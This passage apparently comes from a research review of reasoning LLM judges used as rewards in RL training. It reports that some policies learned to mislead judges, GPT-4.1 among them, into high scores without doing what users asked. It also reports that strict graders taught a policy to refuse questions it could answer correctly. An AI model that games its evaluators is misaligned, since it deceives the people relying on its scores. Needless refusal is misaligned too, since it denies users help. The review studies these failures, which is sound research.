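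The non-reasoning judges learned by supervised training to output only a score. The reasoning judges first imitated the reference judge's critiques and scores, then trained with GRPO on the reward

r = (81 − (ŝ − s)²) / 81

where ŝ is the judge's score and s is the reference score. A score of 6 where the reference gave 8 earns 0.95, and an invalid score earns −1. GRPO mostly taught the judges to finish their outputs properly, cutting malformed ones from 5–10 percent to under 1 percent.

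The researchers then trained three policies with 4B to 8B parameters for up to 1,200 steps on these judges' scores. The reference judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests. In the table, agreement is Krippendorff's alpha times 100, so 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement.

| Judge used for training | Agreement with the reference judge | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
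|---|---|---|
| 14B, no critique | 87.8 | Fell by the end of training |
| 14B, no critique, given written criteria | 89.7 | Similar problem |
| 8B, critique, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Similar problem |
| 8B, imitated low-effort critiques | 79.9 | Worse than with medium effort |
| 8B, imitated medium-effort critiques | 86.0 | Better, but below high effort on average |
| 4B, imitated high-effort critiques | 85.9 | Kept rising |
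| 8B, imitated high-effort critiques | 89.3 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement with the reference judge didn't predict how well the policies trained with it did. The 14B judge without a critique agreed with the reference judge more often than the 4B reasoning judge did, yet its policies ended up with far lower scores from the reference judge. Three judges had an agreement of about 86, but one judge's policies did well, another's did moderately and the third's did badly.

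Among judges without critiques, a larger model delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it at any of the four strengths tested. Training the judge mattered, because an untrained Qwen3-4B prompted to reason and score produced only limited improvement.

Judges trained by reinforcement learning alone wrote critiques, but the policies trained on their verdicts exploited them much as other policies exploited judges that wrote none. This result is the most relevant to recipes such as J1 and JudgeLRM, which also use no example critiques.

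### Why the high scores are misleading

The successful policies' scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The researchers inspected 100 examples from a Llama-3.1-8B policy and found that it had learned to consistently mislead judges into giving it high scores without doing what the user asked. The reference judge kept giving such outputs high scores even after the researchers changed its instructions to target them.

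The outputs also misled GPT-4.1, the judge in Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. The policy scored 89.6 percent on creative writing, close to OpenAI's o3, which scored 92.4. Another Llama policy, trained on a pairwise reasoning judge's verdicts, scored 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 on hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8. An 8B model is very unlikely to be that capable, and the researchers found that this policy also produced misleading outputs. The other two policies trained on the pointwise judges' verdicts scored lower on this benchmark.

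The reasoning judges may have learned the reference judge's weaknesses along with its standards. A policy that exploits a shared weakness gets high scores from both judges. A judge trained by reinforcement learning alone may have different weaknesses, and a policy that exploits those would get low scores from the reference judge. This would explain why imitating the reference judge's critiques mattered so much, but it remains an inference. The study is strong evidence that the way developers train a judge changes what the policy learns, but weak evidence that reasoning judges produce policies that serve users better.

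### Gains with other reasoning judges

Other experiments found gains, some on tests where persuasive writing can't raise the score. *Reward Reasoning Model* used RRM-32B to reward DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on questions without known answers. The 7B model wrote eight answers to each question, and RRM-32B compared each answer with four others chosen at random. Elo ratings, the system used in chess, turned the wins and losses into rewards. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two multiple-choice tests, improved steadily. The gains show that the verdicts were useful, but not how much the critiques contributed, because there was no matching run with a judge that writes no critique.

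The same researchers had three judges label preferences for 80,000 requests and trained Qwen2.5-7B on each set of labels with DPO.

| Source of the labels | Arena-Hard score | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 18.3 | ±1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 51.9 | ±2.9 |
| RRM-7B | 53.8 | ±1.8 |
| RRM-32B | 55.4 | ±2.6 |

Training on RRM-32B's labels produced the best policy, but its 3.5-point lead over the policy trained on GPT-4o's labels could be chance. Training on any of the three sets of labels produced most of the improvement. In DPO on a fixed set of answers, the judge never scores the policy's new answers, so the policy has fewer opportunities to find the judge's mistakes than it would in reinforcement learning.

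Wang and colleagues compared their judge, trained on both verdicts and reasons, with one trained on verdicts alone. They used each judge to train a 30B policy and tested the results on Arena-Hard-V2. On creative writing, the policy scored 41.12 percent before this training, 62.00 after training with the verdict-only judge, and 69.08 after training with the judge that also learned from reasons. On hard prompts, the scores were 12.61, 19.10 and 21.22, respectively. The margins of error are about two points, so the difference between the judges on hard prompts could be chance, but the difference on creative writing is too large for that.

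Wang and colleagues suggest that creative requests often contain requirements, such as word limits, that a judge trained only on verdicts checks less carefully. This explanation is consistent with the vague reasons such a judge gave. But a language model also scores the answers on Arena-Hard-V2, and the March study shows how much a policy can inflate its score there. Human ratings of the two policies' stories would be more convincing.

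*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* limited the risk by using an early version of its policy, from training step 20, although a later one scored higher with the judge. The earlier version had gained 13.2 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and 2.7 points in maths. The reward also included terms for repetition, script and length, so the judge may not account for all of the gains.

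### What passes from the judge to the policy

A judge's uncertainty about a kind of question can affect a policy far more than its knowledge of individual answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) showed this in 814 training runs, in which policies either answered a short factual question or replied "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had a higher expected reward only when the judge would accept the answer more than half the time.

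Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 12 of the 17 training questions about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, but a strict judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. After training, Llama refused to answer 98 percent of the new questions of this kind that it had answered correctly before. It could still answer most of them when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", getting 94 percent of the refused questions right.

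The judge could reject an answer it considered very likely to be right. It gave "Rome" a 96 percent chance of being right for the Roman Republic, but its threshold for accepting an answer was above 98 percent. Yue and Vance confirmed the cause by changing only the verdicts on those 12 answers. With a grader as lenient as the answer key, Llama refused 5 percent of the new questions when the grader accepted all 12 answers and 90 percent when it rejected them all.

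The reward may explain why Llama learned to refuse a whole kind of question when the grader rejected only some of its right answers. Suppose a strict grader rejects Llama's five wrong answers and four of its 12 right ones. Answering these questions then earns 8/17, or 0.47, on average, slightly less than refusing. If Llama can recognise the kind of question but can't predict individual verdicts, it earns the most by refusing them all. In the experiment, four rejections under a strict grader were enough to make Llama refuse 85 percent of these questions.

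Combining judges didn't help, because they doubted the same answers. A majority vote of five equally strict judges made the two policies refuse to name 85 and 95 percent of these capitals. Overall accuracy and refusal rates didn't reveal the problem. By contrast, training with graders that had the right answers corrected only about one extra answer per hundred new questions. The form of answers did carry over to new questions. When a grader rewarded long answers, the policy wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

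These judges gave a probability and wrote no critique, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning causes such doubts. But it suggests why excessive doubt in a trained judge would matter. For example, the proof verifier that became more likely to reject sound proofs might teach a policy to avoid certain kinds of proof. Nobody has tested this, and Yue and Vance's one attempt on a different refusal task was inconclusive.

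### Ties and coarse scores

GRPO has less to learn from when a judge gives many answers the same score. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of answer pairs within a group that receive equal rewards, and the share of groups in which all rewards are equal.

In their example, six answers earn 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0. The six tied answers form 15 of the 28 possible pairs, a tie rate of 53.6 percent. The advantages are +0.47 for the six, −0.28 for the seventh and −2.56 for the last. The policy learns to avoid the worst answer but not which of the six is best.

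Zhang and colleagues had judges check answers to medical and scientific questions against a list of criteria. The judges either marked each criterion true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced ties in all eight settings. Policies trained on ratings scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons, which could easily be chance, but they scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons that used the stronger judge, gpt-oss-20b. By the researchers' measures, that judge's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts, although the two measures aren't strictly comparable. Finer scores can apparently help a policy even when they aren't more accurate.

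More ties don't always produce a worse policy. In one setting, removing the critique raised gpt-oss-20b's tie rate from 34.8 to 69.4 percent and the share of groups with no score differences from 6.2 to 38.8 percent. Yet the policies scored almost the same on the two medical tests (0.262 and 0.323 without the critique, 0.261 and 0.321 with it). Finer scores also have a drawback, because GRPO can magnify an arbitrary difference between a 7 and an 8, just as it magnifies JudgeLRM's smaller reward terms.

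Developers can also reduce ties without changing the scale. The March study did this by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If the judge gives 7 a probability of 60 percent and 8 a probability of 40 percent, the reward is 7.4.

Pairwise judges can avoid ties by naming a winner each time, but comparing every pair of 16 answers takes 120 comparisons. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* arranges the answers in a ring and compares only neighbours, which takes 16 comparisons and shows each answer once in each position. Its developers report that forcing a ranking prevents groups in which every answer gets the same reward. If the reward were just the number of wins, many answers would still tie, since each could win only zero, one or two comparisons.

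### Does critique length affect the policy?

No published study appears to isolate how the length of a judge's critiques affects the policy trained on its verdicts. The closest test is in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, which trained 8B judges to imitate low-, medium- and high-effort critiques. Their critiques averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens respectively, and policies trained with the longer-critique judges scored higher. This gives no sign of harmful overthinking up to an average of about 1,000 tokens.

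However, the judges also differed in accuracy and in what their critiques contained. The low-effort judge was trained on 125,000 examples instead of about 165,000, because the researchers dropped cases where the reference judge's low- and high-effort scores disagreed, which were probably among the harder ones. Success again meant a high score from a reference judge that policies could mislead.

Zhang and colleagues varied whether and where the judge wrote a critique, but not its length. Writing a critique before the verdict produced a better policy than writing none in seven of 16 comparisons and a worse one in eight, with one tie. In 12 of the 16, the best policy came from having the judge give its verdict first and explain it afterwards. An explanation written after the verdict can't affect it, so any advantage over a bare verdict probably comes from the prompt or from chance. Neither of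 the two judges was trained specifically to judge, so the result may not apply to trained reasoning judges.

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Think-RM*, build length into the policy's reward. They assume that a long critique often means a close comparison, so when the verdict is a simple choice between two answers, they divide the reward difference by the critique's length. Suppose answer A beats B and C after critiques of 500 tokens each, and B beats C after 2,000 tokens:

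| Answer | Advantage with equal weights | Advantage after dividing by length |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.94 | +1.14 |
| B | 0 | −0.43 |
| C | −0.94 | −0.71 |

B's win counts for a quarter as much as its loss, so training discourages B instead of having no net effect on it. The smaller weight is reasonable if the judge wrote 2,000 tokens because B and C were nearly equal, but it's a mistake if the judge needed a long calculation to find a decisive error in C, or had already found the error and kept rechecking it.

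Hong and colleagues report better policies than those trained with conventional scalar reward models, but their comparison changes both the judge and the training method. Doubling the length of every critique would have no effect under their formula, because the normalisation cancels it. Padding only some critiques would change what the policy learns, even if every verdict stayed the same.
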